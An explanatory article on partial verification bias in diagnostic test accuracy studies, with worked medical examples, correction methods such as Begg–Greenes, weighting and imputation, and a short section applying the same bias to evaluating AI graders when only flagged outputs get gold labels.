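# Partial verification bias in diagnostic medicine and the checking of only easy AI outputs

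## What is partial verification, and how does it distort error rates?

Partial verification bias is an error in the measured accuracy of a diagnostic test. Researchers measure a new test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a definitive test, such as a biopsy. Often only some of the patients have the definitive test, and they tend to be the ones who already looked ill. An error rate computed from those patients alone can be far from the rate among everyone who took the new test. Medical statisticians have worked on the problem since the late 1970s. People who evaluate AI systems now face a version of it, because they too can confirm only some of a system's answers.

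### The two tests and the four possible results

The index test is the test whose accuracy is being studied. The reference standard, or gold standard, is the best available way to find out whether the patient has the condition. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) give examples from emergency medicine in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. For an elbow fracture, being unable to fully straighten the elbow is a positive index test, and an x-ray is the reference standard. For a blood clot in the lung, the index test may be a scan and the reference standard an angiogram, which is an x-ray of the blood vessels after an injection of dye.

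If both tests give a plain yes or no, every patient falls into one of four cells:

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Index test positive | a (true positives) | c (false positives) |
| Index test negative | b (false negatives) | d (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, a/(a + b). Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative, d/(c + d). Both are calculated within the columns of the table, while the predictive values are calculated within its rows. The positive predictive value is the share of people testing positive who have the condition, a/(a + c), and the negative predictive value is the share of people testing negative who do not have it, d/(b + d).

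A test's sensitivity and specificity can be very different from its predictive values. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, uses an invented screening test on 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The test flags 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 80%. It clears 810 of the 900 healthy people, so its specificity is 90%. But healthy people so outnumber ill people that a 10% false positive rate means 90 of them are flagged. Only 80 of the 170 people flagged are ill, so the positive predictive value is 47%. Of the 830 people cleared, 810 are healthy, so the negative predictive value is 98%.

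To fill in that table, a researcher has to know for all 1,000 people who is ill and who is not.

### Who gets the reference standard

Researchers usually do not know how many of the unverified patients have the disease. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives prostate cancer as the typical case. The index test is the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and the reference standard is a biopsy. Doctors recommend the biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer.

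There are good reasons for sparing those men. Biopsies, angiograms and operations are invasive, expensive and risky, and a patient whose first test came back negative has little reason to have one. Sometimes the procedure would be unethical. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) report in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that doctors now consider it unethical to perform angiography for a lung clot on low-risk patients, such as those with few clinical signs and a negative blood test. Sometimes the procedure is impossible. A PET scan shows possible metastases as hotspots, which a doctor can biopsy, but if the scan shows no hotspots, the doctor doesn't know where to take tissue. Sometimes patients miss the reference standard for no known reason. In one prostate screening study that de Groot and colleagues describe, 145 of 1,000 men met the criterion for the reference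 standard, but 54 of the 145 never had it.

The pattern is similar for coronary artery disease. Most patients with a positive exercise stress test go on to coronary angiography, while patients with a negative one do not unless something else suggests disease.

The problem has had several names. Alonzo credits "work-up bias" to Ransohoff and Feinstein in 1978 (the work-up is the further tests that follow a suspicious finding) and "verification bias" to Begg and Greenes in 1983, who also supplied one of the early correction methods. The two terms are now synonyms, and Kohn and colleagues list "referral bias" and "ascertainment bias" as further synonyms. They use "partial verification bias", following Lijmer and colleagues, to distinguish it from differential verification, in which the remaining patients get a different and usually weaker check, such as a follow-up call.

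Verification bias remained common after it was named. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites several reviews that counted it. Greenes and Begg found verification bias that the investigators had not recognised in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Philbrick, Horwitz and Feinstein found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, and Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. These reviews covered different kinds of study, so they do not show a trend. The bias is still common in at least one field. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid nodules, found that it was the most frequent source of bias, because generally only nodules that surgeons had removed had a tissue diagnosis. Some of the index tests in that review were AI models.

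### Five hundred people and one imaging test

Cronin and Vickers give a hypothetical example in which a screening programme examines 500 people with an imaging test for cancer. The image is abnormal in 100 of them. Their doctors strongly recommend a biopsy, 75 agree, and 50 of those 75 have cancer. The other 400 people have normal images. Forty of them have a biopsy anyway, and 5 of those 40 have cancer.

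| | Biopsy: disease | Biopsy: no disease | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal image | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal image | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

The naive estimates of sensitivity and specificity leave out the 385 people without a biopsy and use only the verified subset, the 115 who had one. The image was abnormal in 50 of the 55 people with confirmed disease, a sensitivity of 91%, and normal in 35 of the 60 confirmed free of it, a specificity of 58%. These estimates suggest that the imaging test catches nearly every cancer but often raises false alarms.

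This calculation left out the people who had no biopsy. One in eight of the biopsied people with normal images had cancer. If the same rate holds for the 360 who were not biopsied, 45 of them also have cancer, and the normal-image group contains 50 cancers rather than 5. Two thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal images had cancer, so at that rate the whole group of 100 contains about 67 cancers. The programme then has about 117 cancers, of which the imaging test flagged 67, a sensitivity of 57%. About 383 people are free of cancer, and 350 of them had normal images, a specificity of 91%.

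The test therefore misses more than four in ten cancers and seldom raises a false alarm, the reverse of the naive reading. A clinic that relied on the 91% figure would give a clean result to about 50 people who have cancer and send them home.

The naive estimates were wrong because 75% of patients who tested positive had a biopsy, compared with 10% of those who tested negative. The estimates therefore counted only 5 of the 50 false negatives, which made sensitivity look too high, and only 35 of the 350 true negatives, which made specificity look too low.

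### How large the bias is

When the decision to verify depends only on the index test result, two verification probabilities determine the size of the bias. These are the chance that a person who tests positive receives the reference standard (p₁) and the chance that a person who tests negative does (p₀). In the example, p₁ is 0.75 and p₀ is 0.10.

Take the four cells a, b, c and d from the first table, as they would stand if everyone had the reference standard. On average, the verified subset contains p₁a true positives, p₀b false negatives, p₁c false positives and p₀d true negatives. It is easiest to work with odds here. The odds of sensitivity are the number of ill people whom the test flags divided by the number whom it misses, or a/b. In the verified subset they become

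naive odds of sensitivity = p₁a / p₀b = (a/b) × (p₁/p₀).

The odds of specificity are d/c, and they become

naive odds of specificity = p₀d / p₁c = (d/c) ÷ (p₁/p₀).

Selective checking multiplies the odds of sensitivity by the ratio of the two verification probabilities and divides the odds of specificity by the same ratio. In the imaging example, the ratio is 0.75/0.10, or 7.5. The odds of sensitivity therefore rise from 66.7/50 = 1.33 in the whole group to 50/5 = 10 in the verified subset, and the odds of specificity fall from 10.5 to 1.4.

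Alonzo's example of 1,000 people is a cleaner check because the true values are known by construction. If everyone who tests positive gets the reference standard but only 10% of those who test negative do, the ratio of verification rates is 10. The true sensitivity is 80%, or odds of 4, so the naive odds should be 4 × 10 = 40, which is a sensitivity of 98%. The true specificity is 90%, or odds of 9, so the naive odds should be 9 / 10 = 0.9, which is a specificity of 47%. Alonzo gets the same two figures from the cell counts.

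In the formula, the bias depends on the ratio of the verification rates for positives and negatives, not on the total amount of checking. Verifying 75% of the positives and 10% of the negatives produces the same bias as verifying 7.5% and 1%, and enrolling ten times as many patients does not reduce it. A study that verified a random 5% of all patients would have wide margins of error but no bias of this kind, because its ratio would be 1.

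The formula also shows that a poor test can have a high naive sensitivity. A test that catches only half of the ill people has odds of 1, but with a ratio of 10 it will appear to catch 91% of them.

But the product of the two odds, which epidemiologists call the diagnostic odds ratio, does not change. In the imaging example, it is 14 both before correction (10 × 1.4) and after (1.33 × 10.5). Selective checking shifts a test's measured balance between missed cases and false alarms without affecting this summary of its overall ability to discriminate.

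In the most extreme case, nobody with a negative result receives the reference standard, so p₀ is zero. Everyone in the verified subset then has a positive test, which makes the naive sensitivity 100% and the naive specificity 0%, regardless of the test's true accuracy. Kohn and colleagues describe a real study that came close to this. It measured how well pain in the lower right abdomen indicates appendicitis in children. The reference standard was the condition of the appendix found at surgery, so all 1,366 children in the study had had their appendix removed. The pain appeared to be 96% sensitive and 5% specific. These figures make it look useless as a sign of appendicitis because children without it rarely have the surgery.

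### Why the predictive values survive

The same substitution leaves the predictive values, which are calculated within rows, unchanged. Among verified people with a positive test, the share who are ill is p₁a/(p₁a + p₁c). The p₁ cancels, leaving a/(a + c), the true positive predictive value. In the other row, p₀ cancels in the same way. In the imaging example, 50 of the 75 biopsied people with abnormal images had the disease, and this 67% is also the best estimate for all 100 people with abnormal images. In Alonzo's example, the predictive values are 47% and 98% with either full or partial verification.

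A study can therefore badly misestimate how many cancers a test misses, yet correctly estimate how likely someone who tests positive is to have cancer. This holds only if the test result alone decides who gets the reference standard, and doctors usually have other information to consider.

Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, use newborn jaundice as an example. The index test is how far down the baby's body the yellow colour reaches, and the reference standard is the level of bilirubin, the yellow pigment, in the blood. A baby with little visible jaundice may still have the blood test if an earlier test has shown that the mother's antibodies are destroying the baby's red cells. Because these babies are more likely to have high bilirubin, it is more common in the verified babies with little visible jaundice than in all babies with little visible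 jaundice, and the negative predictive value comes out too low. The positive predictive value can err in either direction. It is too high if doctors skip the reference standard for patients whose positive results look like false alarms, and too low if they skip it for patients so plainly ill that confirmation seems pointless.

Three terms keep these situations apart:

- **Missing at random:** whether a case was verified depends only on recorded facts, such as the test result, the patient's age or an antibody test.
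- **Missing not at random:** whether a case was verified still depends on its true status after the recorded facts are taken into account, as when a doctor orders a biopsy because the patient looks unwell and writes nothing down. (Alonzo's word for this is "nonignorable".)
- **Positivity:** every kind of case has some chance of being verified, a requirement that fails for the PET scan without a hotspot.

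The first condition can hold for the jaundiced babies, even though their predictive values are inaccurate, if the antibody result is recorded and explains who had the blood test. The odds formula above works only under the stricter condition that the index test result is the only recorded fact that affects who is verified.

Alonzo reanalyses a study in which Iglesias-Garriz and colleagues gave stress echocardiography, an ultrasound examination of the heart under strain, to 487 people who had come to an emergency room with chest pain. Angiography followed for 62.5% of those who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative, a ratio of about 9. Correcting for partial verification lowers the sensitivity from 74% to 24% and raises the specificity from 65% to 94%. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the 24% deserves some suspicion. Only 28 of the 407 people with a negative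 result had angiography, and 15 of the 28 had significant coronary disease. The correction assumes that these 28 were typical, which would mean that about 218 of the 407 had the disease. It seems at least as likely that doctors chose them because something other than the echo was worrying, in which case the true sensitivity is above 24%. As de Groot and colleagues point out, nobody can test the assumption with the data at hand, because the necessary information was never recorded.

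### The same table for AI outputs

The same distortion can arise when the cases are AI outputs instead of patients. Suppose an AI system writes answers, proofs or programs, and a second model or program, an AI grader, judges whether each one is right. The grader is the index test, and a positive result means that it flags the output as wrong. The reference standard might be a formal proof check or an expert review, and its verdict on a single output is a gold label. Gold labels take money and expert time, so an evaluator may spend most of them on the outputs that the grader has flagged. The errors that the grader missed are then among the unflagged outputs, which are rarely checked, and its sensitivity to errors looks better than it is, by the same ratio as before. Researchers already meet this problem with programs that search medical records for patients with a given condition. *An Online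 Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* warns of verification bias when researchers validate such a program on a sample enriched with positives and don't adjust for the enrichment. AI outputs can also raise a problem that resembles the PET scan more than the PSA test. Some outputs are easy to confirm and others have no practical check. If the easy ones are also more often right, the verified outputs differ from the rest in their error rate, which is what the evaluator wants to measure.

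## How does the Begg–Greenes correction work?

The corrected figures for the imaging test on 500 people were based on the assumption that people without a biopsy had cancer at the same rate as biopsied people with the same kind of image. Begg and Greenes turned this reasoning into a general method in 1983. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call it the first correction in the field, and statisticians still use it as a baseline for newer ones. The method uses test results from all patients, including the unverified ones, and disease rates from the verified subset.

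### The assumption

The method assumes that patients with the same test result are equally likely to have the disease whether or not they had the reference standard.

This is a claim about patients, but it follows from a claim about doctors. Write D for having the disease, T+ and T− for a positive and a negative index test, and V for having had the reference standard. Bayes' theorem gives the disease rate among verified positives:

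P(D | T+, V) = P(D | T+) × P(V | T+, D) / P(V | T+)

If doctors are equally likely to verify ill and healthy patients among those who test positive, then P(V | T+, D) equals P(V | T+). The two terms cancel, and the disease rate among verified positives equals the rate among all positives. The same holds for negatives. Doctors can verify 30% of the positives and 3% of the negatives, as long as illness doesn't affect whom they choose within each group. The odds formula required the same strict condition.

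### From Bayes' theorem to a formula

In this notation, sensitivity is P(T+ | D). By the definition of conditional probability,

P(T+ | D) = P(T+ and D) / P(D).

The numerator is the share of all patients who are both positive and ill. It equals the share who test positive multiplied by the share of those who are ill, or P(T+) × P(D | T+). The denominator is the share of all patients who are ill. Every ill patient tested either positive or negative, so it is the sum of two such products:

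P(T+ | D) = P(T+) P(D | T+) / [P(T+) P(D | T+) + P(T−) P(D | T−)]

Selective checking distorts rates among the ill, but the right-hand side does not include any such rates. P(T+) and P(T−) are known because everyone had the index test. P(D | T+) and P(D | T−) are disease rates among people with the same test result, and under the assumption, a researcher can calculate them from the verified subset.

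All that remains is to put in the counts. Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of patients who tested positive and negative. Let s₁ and s₀ be the numbers of verified patients in those two groups who turned out to be ill, and r₁ and r₀ the numbers who turned out to be healthy. Then

corrected sensitivity = n₁ s₁/(s₁ + r₁) ÷ [n₁ s₁/(s₁ + r₁) + n₀ s₀/(s₀ + r₀)]

corrected specificity = n₀ r₀/(s₀ + r₀) ÷ [n₀ r₀/(s₀ + r₀) + n₁ r₁/(s₁ + r₁)].

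Each product is an expected number of patients. For example, n₀ s₀/(s₀ + r₀) is the expected number of ill people among everyone who tested negative.

Alonzo's invented screening test, which has a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, can be used to check the correction. If every positive but only a tenth of the negatives are verified, the researcher sees 80 ill and 90 healthy people among the positives, and 2 ill and 81 healthy people among the 83 verified negatives. The formula estimates 830 × 2/83 = 20 ill people among all 830 negatives. The estimated sensitivity is then 80/100 and the estimated specificity 810/900, which match the true values. They match exactly only because the verified tenth contains exactly a tenth of the 20 missed cases. A random tenth could easily have contained one or four of them, and the corrected sensitivity would then have been 89% or 67%. The method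 removes the bias on average, but the estimate from any single study still depends on which negatives happen to be verified.

### The thallium scans

Cecil, Kosinski and colleagues (1996), in *The importance of work-up (verification) bias correction*, applied the correction to a heart scan. The patient exercises, or takes a drug that has a similar effect on the heart, and receives an injection of radioactive thallium. A camera then shows which parts of the heart muscle are getting too little blood. The researchers used coronary angiography as the reference standard and defined disease as a narrowing of more than 50% in a coronary artery or major branch.

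The researchers went through the reports of 4,354 scans from 1986 to 1992. They excluded patients who had already had a heart attack or an angiogram, which left 2,688. Of these, 471 had angiography within 90 days of the scan. Arifin and Yusof give the full counts:

| | Disease | No disease | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

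The naive sensitivity is 195/200, or 97.5%, and the naive specificity is 39/271, or 14.4%. By these figures, the scan rarely misses the disease but gives about six in seven healthy people an abnormal result.

To correct them, take the disease rate in each row of the verified subset and apply it to the whole row:

| | Expected with disease | Expected without disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 1,423 × 195/427 = 650 | 1,423 × 232/427 = 773 | 1,423 |
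| Normal scan | 1,265 × 5/44 = 144 | 1,265 × 39/44 = 1,121 | 1,265 |

The corrected sensitivity is 650/(650 + 144), or 81.9%. The corrected specificity is 1,121/(1,121 + 773), or 59.2%. The scan misses nearly one case in five and gives a false alarm to about four healthy people in ten. It is therefore worse at ruling the disease out than it first appeared, but much better at sparing healthy people an angiogram.

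The odds formula gives the same result, because the Begg–Greenes correction in effect reverses the bias that the formula describes. Doctors verified 30.0% of the patients with abnormal scans and 3.5% of those with normal scans, a ratio of about 8.6. The naive odds of sensitivity are 195/5 = 39. Dividing 39 by 8.6 gives odds of about 4.5, which is a sensitivity of 82%.

The predictive values stay at 45.7% (positive) and 88.6% (negative), because the correction takes them from the verified subset as they stand.

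### Why the confidence interval is wide

The naive sensitivity has a 95% confidence interval of 95% to 99.7%. The interval for the corrected sensitivity is 68% to 93%, which is several times as wide and does not overlap the first. Anyone who chose the estimate with the narrower interval would therefore choose the wrong one.

Arifin and Yusof obtained the wider interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the verified patients at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the sensitivity each time. They also give a formula that produces almost the same interval and makes it easier to see where the width comes from. The variance of the corrected sensitivity is [Se(1 − Se)]², where Se is the corrected sensitivity itself, multiplied by the sum of three terms:

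| What is uncertain | Term | Value in the thallium data |
|---|---|---|
| How many patients test positive | n/(n₀n₁) | 0.0015 |
| Disease rate with an abnormal scan | r₁/[s₁(s₁ + r₁)] | 0.0028 |
| Disease rate with a normal scan | r₀/[s₀(s₀ + r₀)] | 0.1773 |

Here n is the total number of patients. The term for the disease rate among patients with a normal scan makes up nearly 98% of the sum because s₀ is only 5. Each of the 44 verified patients with a normal scan represents about 29 people, so one more or one fewer diagnosis among them changes the estimate of missed cases by about 29. If angiography had found disease in four of the 44, the corrected sensitivity would have been 85%. With six, it would have been 79%.

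More checking makes the sensitivity estimate more precise only if the right patients are checked. If the doctors had sent all 996 remaining patients with abnormal scans for angiography and found disease at the same rate as before, the formula gives a margin of error on the sensitivity that would have stayed at about ±12 percentage points. Another 44 angiograms on patients with normal scans, again with the same disease rate, would have cut it to about ±9.

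The same five patients have little effect on the specificity, whose interval is 55% to 62%. Specificity depends only on people without the disease, and the verified patients with normal scans include 39 such people. Cecil and colleagues report a corrected sensitivity of 82 ± 6% and a corrected specificity of 59 ± 2%. These margins match one standard error, so the 95% intervals are about twice as wide.

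### When age also affects who is checked

Doctors consider more than the scan when deciding whom to send for angiography. If they send older patients more readily, and older patients are also more often ill, the verified patients with normal scans will be older and sicker than the rest. Their disease rate is then too high to apply to everyone with a normal scan. The remedy is to make the assumption within narrower groups, or strata. Patients of the same age group with the same scan result should be equally likely to have the disease whether or not they were verified.

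In a hypothetical clinic, 1,000 people test negative, half of them under 60. Doctors verify the disease status of 5% of the younger people and 20% of the older ones.

| Test-negative people | Total | Verified | Ill among verified | Estimated ill in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 500 | 25 | 1 | 500 × 1/25 = 20 |
| 60 and over | 500 | 100 | 20 | 500 × 20/100 = 100 |
| Everyone, ignoring age | 1,000 | 125 | 21 | 1,000 × 21/125 = 168 |

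Correcting within age groups gives 20 + 100 = 120 missed cases, while ignoring age gives 168. If the test also caught 480 ill people, all of them confirmed, its estimated sensitivity is 480/600, or 80%, when the correction is done within age groups and 480/648, or 74%, when it ignores age. The researcher fills in the expected count for each cell in each age group and adds the counts across groups before calculating sensitivity and specificity.

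Age matters here because it affects both who is verified and who is ill. If the doctors had verified 10% of each age group, they would have found 2 ill people among 50 younger people and 10 among 50 older people. The pooled estimate would have been 1,000 × 12/100 = 120, the same as the stratified one. Leaving out a trait that affects only the doctors' choice, or only the risk of disease, does not cause bias.

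Arifin and Yusof split the patients in the thallium data at age 60. The corrected sensitivity rises from 81.9% to 84.0%, and the specificity barely changes, at 59.1%. The predictive values now change too. The positive predictive value falls from 45.7% to 44.4%, and the negative predictive value rises from 88.6% to 90.5%, which lowers the estimated number of people with normal scans who have the disease from 144 to about 120. The verified patients with normal scans must therefore have come disproportionately from the age group with more disease, presumably the older one. But the two-point rise in sensitivity is small compared with its new interval, 70% to 94%. That interval is as wide as the old one because adjusting for age removes a possible bias but doesn't add verified patients.

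### Too many traits for the patients available

Each two-category trait added to the correction doubles the number of strata. The thallium data include age, sex and the kind of stress (exercise or drug), each in two categories, which makes eight strata for each scan result. The 44 verified patients with normal scans would average between five and six per stratum. Only five of them had the disease, so at least three of the eight strata would contain no verified patient with the disease, and the method would estimate that the scan missed nobody in those strata. A stratum with no verified patients would have no estimate, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Ten two-category traits would make 1,024 strata for each scan result, more than twice the number of angiograms in the whole study.

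Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in a prostate cancer study, described in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening tests*. In the study, 403 men had complete results on three index tests: an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and PSA. Doctors advised a biopsy for any man who was positive on at least one. Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible combinations of results, and the researchers applied the correction within each combination.

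Among the men without a biopsy, 220 had tested negative on all three tests. Only one man with three negative results had a biopsy, because software that read the MRI scans had flagged a suspicious area. The method therefore used his result alone to estimate how many of the 220 had significant cancer. The corrected total was only 18 significant cancers among the 403 men, so his biopsy cannot have found one. If it had, the method would have assigned significant cancer to all 220, and well over half the men in the study would have counted as having it.

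A regression model avoids splitting the patients up so finely. Arifin and Yusof credit this extension to Alonzo and Pepe. The researcher uses the verified patients to fit a logistic regression, an equation for the odds of disease. For the thallium data it could be

log odds of disease = β₀ + β₁(abnormal scan) + β₂(60 or over) + β₃(male) + β₄(drug stress),

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits the patient and 0 if not. The fitted equation gives every patient, verified or not, a predicted probability of disease, ρ. The corrected sensitivity is the sum of ρ over the patients who tested positive, divided by the sum of ρ over all patients. The corrected specificity is the sum of (1 − ρ) over those who tested negative, divided by the sum of (1 − ρ) over all. A patient with a ρ of 0.2 counts as a fifth of a case.

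If the equation contains only the scan result, ρ is 195/427 for everyone with an abnormal scan and 5/44 for everyone with a normal one, and the calculation gives the same 81.9% as before. The saturated model, at the other extreme, has a separate term for every combination of scan result and traits, and it reproduces the stratified correction exactly. Arifin (2025), in the manual for *PVBcorrect*, a free software package that performs these corrections, equates the saturated model with Begg and Greenes's original method. The package uses this model only if the user requests it.

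The equation above has five numbers to estimate, whereas full stratification has sixteen disease rates. It can also use age in years instead of an arbitrary cutoff at 60. It needs fewer numbers because it assumes that each trait multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor whatever the scan result. The 427 verified patients with abnormal scans can then provide most of the information about how age affects risk, and the model applies it to the patients with normal scans. If age matters much more in one group than in the other, the predictions will be wrong, and five diseased patients with normal scans are too few for anyone to detect the error.

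Regression also requires enough cases. Day and colleagues cite a common guideline of at least ten patients with the disease for each variable in the equation, and they had 16 confirmed cancers for three tests. They checked whether the tests' effects depended on one another, found no statistically significant interaction, and dropped the interaction terms. With 16 cancers, though, only a very large interaction would have shown up. They then used the predicted probabilities to fill in the missing biopsy results at random 100 times and averaged the estimates.

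The specificity of MRI was almost the same with either method, at 78.9% with strata and 78.8% with regression, compared with a naive 50.7%. Its sensitivity differed by more than five points on the same data, at 87.9% with strata and 82.2% with regression, most likely because the regression gave each of the 220 men with three negative tests a small chance of cancer, while the stratified method gave them none. Adding Firth's correction, a penalty that reduces the exaggerated effects typical of small samples, raised the regression's sensitivity estimate to 87.5%. The intervals for all three sensitivity estimates overlap widely.

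### What has to come from outside the data

The correction needs the number of patients with each test result, including those who never had the reference standard. Cecil and colleagues could correct their figures because the hospital's database held the scans of the 2,217 patients without an angiogram. The appendicitis study, in which every child had surgery, had no such records. The correction also assumes that the reference standard is correct. If angiography gives the wrong result for some narrowings, the correction carries those errors into the expected counts and scales them up.

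A study can collect those records but, as with the echocardiography data, they can't show whether the verified patients resemble the unverified ones. Begg and Greenes stated that any adjustment requires an assumption about how cases were selected for verification. Researchers can support this assumption only by knowing how the doctors chose patients, for example by following a protocol that picked them at random, or by going back to verify some of the patients the doctors passed over. Adding age or sex to the model makes the assumption easier to believe but does not test it.

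The confidence interval of 68% to 93% for the thallium scan allows for chance in which patients were verified, but it is calculated as if the assumption were correct. The sensitivity was about 90% if the disease was half as common among the 1,221 unverified patients with normal scans as among the 44 verified ones, and about 70% if it was twice as common. The 471 angiograms are equally compatible with both possibilities.

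## What do weighting and imputation add?

The Begg–Greenes correction estimates how many of the unverified patients are ill. Later methods do this by giving some verified patients more weight or by filling in the missing diagnoses. They also assume that verification is missing at random, so they can't show whether the 44 verified patients with normal thallium scans were typical. For a single yes-or-no test, they give nearly the same answer as the Begg–Greenes correction. They are more useful when a study has many recorded traits or when the test result is a number.

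### Weighting the verified patients

Inverse-probability weighting comes from survey sampling, where Horvitz and Thompson introduced it in 1952. If a survey interviews one household in ten, each interviewed household counts as ten. Similarly, a verified patient who had a one in ten chance of verification counts as ten patients, representing herself and nine similar patients who never had the reference standard.

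Write π for a patient's verification probability. Let T, V and D each be 1 or 0, with T = 1 for a positive index test, V = 1 for a patient who had the reference standard and D = 1 for a patient with the disease. Then

corrected sensitivity = Σ (T × V × D / π) ÷ Σ (V × D / π).

Both sums run over all patients, but the unverified ones add nothing because their V is 0. The first sum counts each verified ill patient who tested positive 1/π times, and the second does the same for all verified ill patients. For specificity, (1 − D) replaces D and (1 − T) replaces T.

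In the thallium data, doctors verified 427 of 1,423 patients with abnormal scans, so each of the 427 has a weight of 1,423/427, or 3.33. They verified 44 of 1,265 patients with normal scans, so each of those has a weight of 28.75. The 195 verified patients who were ill and had abnormal scans therefore count as 650, and the 5 who were ill and had normal scans count as 144. The corrected sensitivity is 650/794, or 81.9%, the same as the Begg–Greenes figure.

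The two methods agree because they multiply the same numbers in a different order. Begg and Greenes multiply the number of patients who tested positive by the disease rate among those of them who were verified, n₁ × s₁/(s₁ + r₁). Weighting multiplies the number of verified ill patients who tested positive by the inverse of the verification rate, s₁ × n₁/(s₁ + r₁). The same holds for the other cells of the table, and within strata. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* applies the weights to a pair of tests that each give a score instead of a yes or no. Of the 111 patients who scored 1 on both tests, 109 had the reference standard. Eight of those 109 were ill, and weighting counts them as 8 × 111/109, or 8.15.

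### Modelling the disease, the checking or both

The methods can give different estimates when a researcher uses regression instead of strata, because each then needs a different equation. Alonzo and Pepe (2005), in *Assessing accuracy of a continuous screening test*, compared several versions and applied them to a study of newborn hearing tests. One version, which they call full imputation, is the regression extension of Begg and Greenes. It gives every patient a predicted probability of disease, ρ, even if the patient's true status is known.

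Mean score imputation keeps the known diagnoses and uses ρ only for the unverified patients. For a yes-or-no test, this usually gives the same result as using ρ for every patient, because an ordinary logistic regression that includes the test result predicts the same total number of cases among verified positives as was observed, and likewise among verified negatives.

Weighting requires an equation for who gets checked, which is often easier to estimate than one for who has the disease. In the thallium data, researchers know whether each of the 2,688 patients had angiography, but they know the disease status of only 471. In some studies, the investigators set the verification probabilities, so they don't need to estimate them. But even a good model of who gets checked doesn't make the estimate precise if few patients with negative results were checked. Each of the five ill patients with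 normal scans still has a weight of almost 29.

The doubly robust method uses both equations. It counts each patient as

ρ + V × (D − ρ)/π.

The doubly robust estimator starts with every patient's predicted probability of disease, then corrects these predictions using the prediction errors in verified patients, each multiplied by that patient's weight.

The hypothetical clinic with 1,000 test-negative people shows how this works. Doctors there verified 25 of 500 people under 60 and found 1 ill, and verified 100 of 500 older people and found 20 ill. The correct estimate of missed cases was 120. A disease equation that leaves out age gives everyone the pooled rate of 21/125, or 0.168, and predicts 168 missed cases. Among the 25 younger verified people, it predicts 4.2 ill but only 1 was, an excess of 3.2. Each of them represents 20 people, so the method subtracts 3.2 × 20, or 64. Among the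 100 older verified people, it predicts 16.8 ill but 20 were, a shortfall of 3.2. Each of them represents 5 people, so the method adds 3.2 × 5, or 16. The corrected total is 168 − 64 + 16, or 120.

Now suppose that the disease equation includes age but the checking equation does not. The predictions then match the verified people in both age groups, so the errors add up to zero, and it doesn't matter that the weights are wrong. The estimates of missed cases are as follows:

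| Which equations include age | Mean score imputation | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Only the disease equation | 120 | 168 | 120 |
| Only the checking equation | 168 | 120 | 120 |
| Neither | 168 | 168 | 168 |

If either equation is right, the doubly robust estimate is consistent, meaning it approaches the true value as the study grows. Alonzo and Pepe recommend it for this reason, according to Alonzo. But if doctors verify patients who look unwell and don't record how they looked, the equations both lack that fact and can both be wrong, which puts the study in the bottom row of the table. The method can also be unstable when some patients have a very small π. If π is 0.005, one surprising diagnosis adds nearly 200 cases.

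Researchers who distrust the equations can use methods that rely on them less. Arifin and Yusof describe one by He and McDermott, which uses the checking equation only to sort patients into groups with similar chances of verification. The researcher then corrects within a handful of groups, instead of the hundreds that many separate traits would produce. *Nonparametric Estimation of ROC Surfaces Under Verification Bias* (2016) avoids a disease equation altogether. It estimates an unverified patient's status from the most similar verified patients, called nearest neighbours. This method also depends on having enough verified patients, because otherwise even the nearest neighbours may not be very similar to the patient.

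Alonzo and Pepe designed their methods for continuous tests, such as PSA, whose sensitivity and specificity change with the cutoff. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every cutoff, and the area under it summarises how well the test separates ill people from healthy ones. Alonzo notes that selective checking can make the naive area too small or too large, depending on how doctors choose patients and how accurate the test is. The researcher corrects the curve by applying the chosen formula at every cutoff.

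### Filling in the missing diagnoses many times

Multiple imputation gives each unverified patient a definite diagnosis, drawn at random. The researcher uses the verified patients to estimate the probability of disease from the test result and any recorded traits. A patient with a probability of 0.2 gets a disease diagnosis in about a fifth of the draws. The researcher then calculates sensitivity in the ordinary way, repeats the process many times and averages the results. A full version also redraws the disease rates in each round, because five cases among 44 patients leave the true rate uncertain.

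The repetition is needed for an honest margin of error. A researcher who filled in the thallium data once, and treated the invented diagnoses as real, would have about 800 ill patients and a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points on the sensitivity. Rubin's rules, the standard way to combine the rounds, add the variation between rounds:

total variance = average variance within a round + (1 + 1/M) × variance between rounds,

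where M is the number of rounds. With 85 rounds, Arifin and Yusof obtained a sensitivity of 80.3% and a standard error of 6.7 points. With Begg–Greenes, they had 81.9% and 6.4 points.

The small gap in sensitivity comes from the patients with normal scans. Multiple imputation classified 13.1% of them as diseased, while angiography found disease in 11.4% of those who were verified. This is probably because multiple imputation redraws the disease rate. A low rate has more room to rise than to fall, so the redrawn rates are too high on average.

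### The dispute over Begg–Greenes

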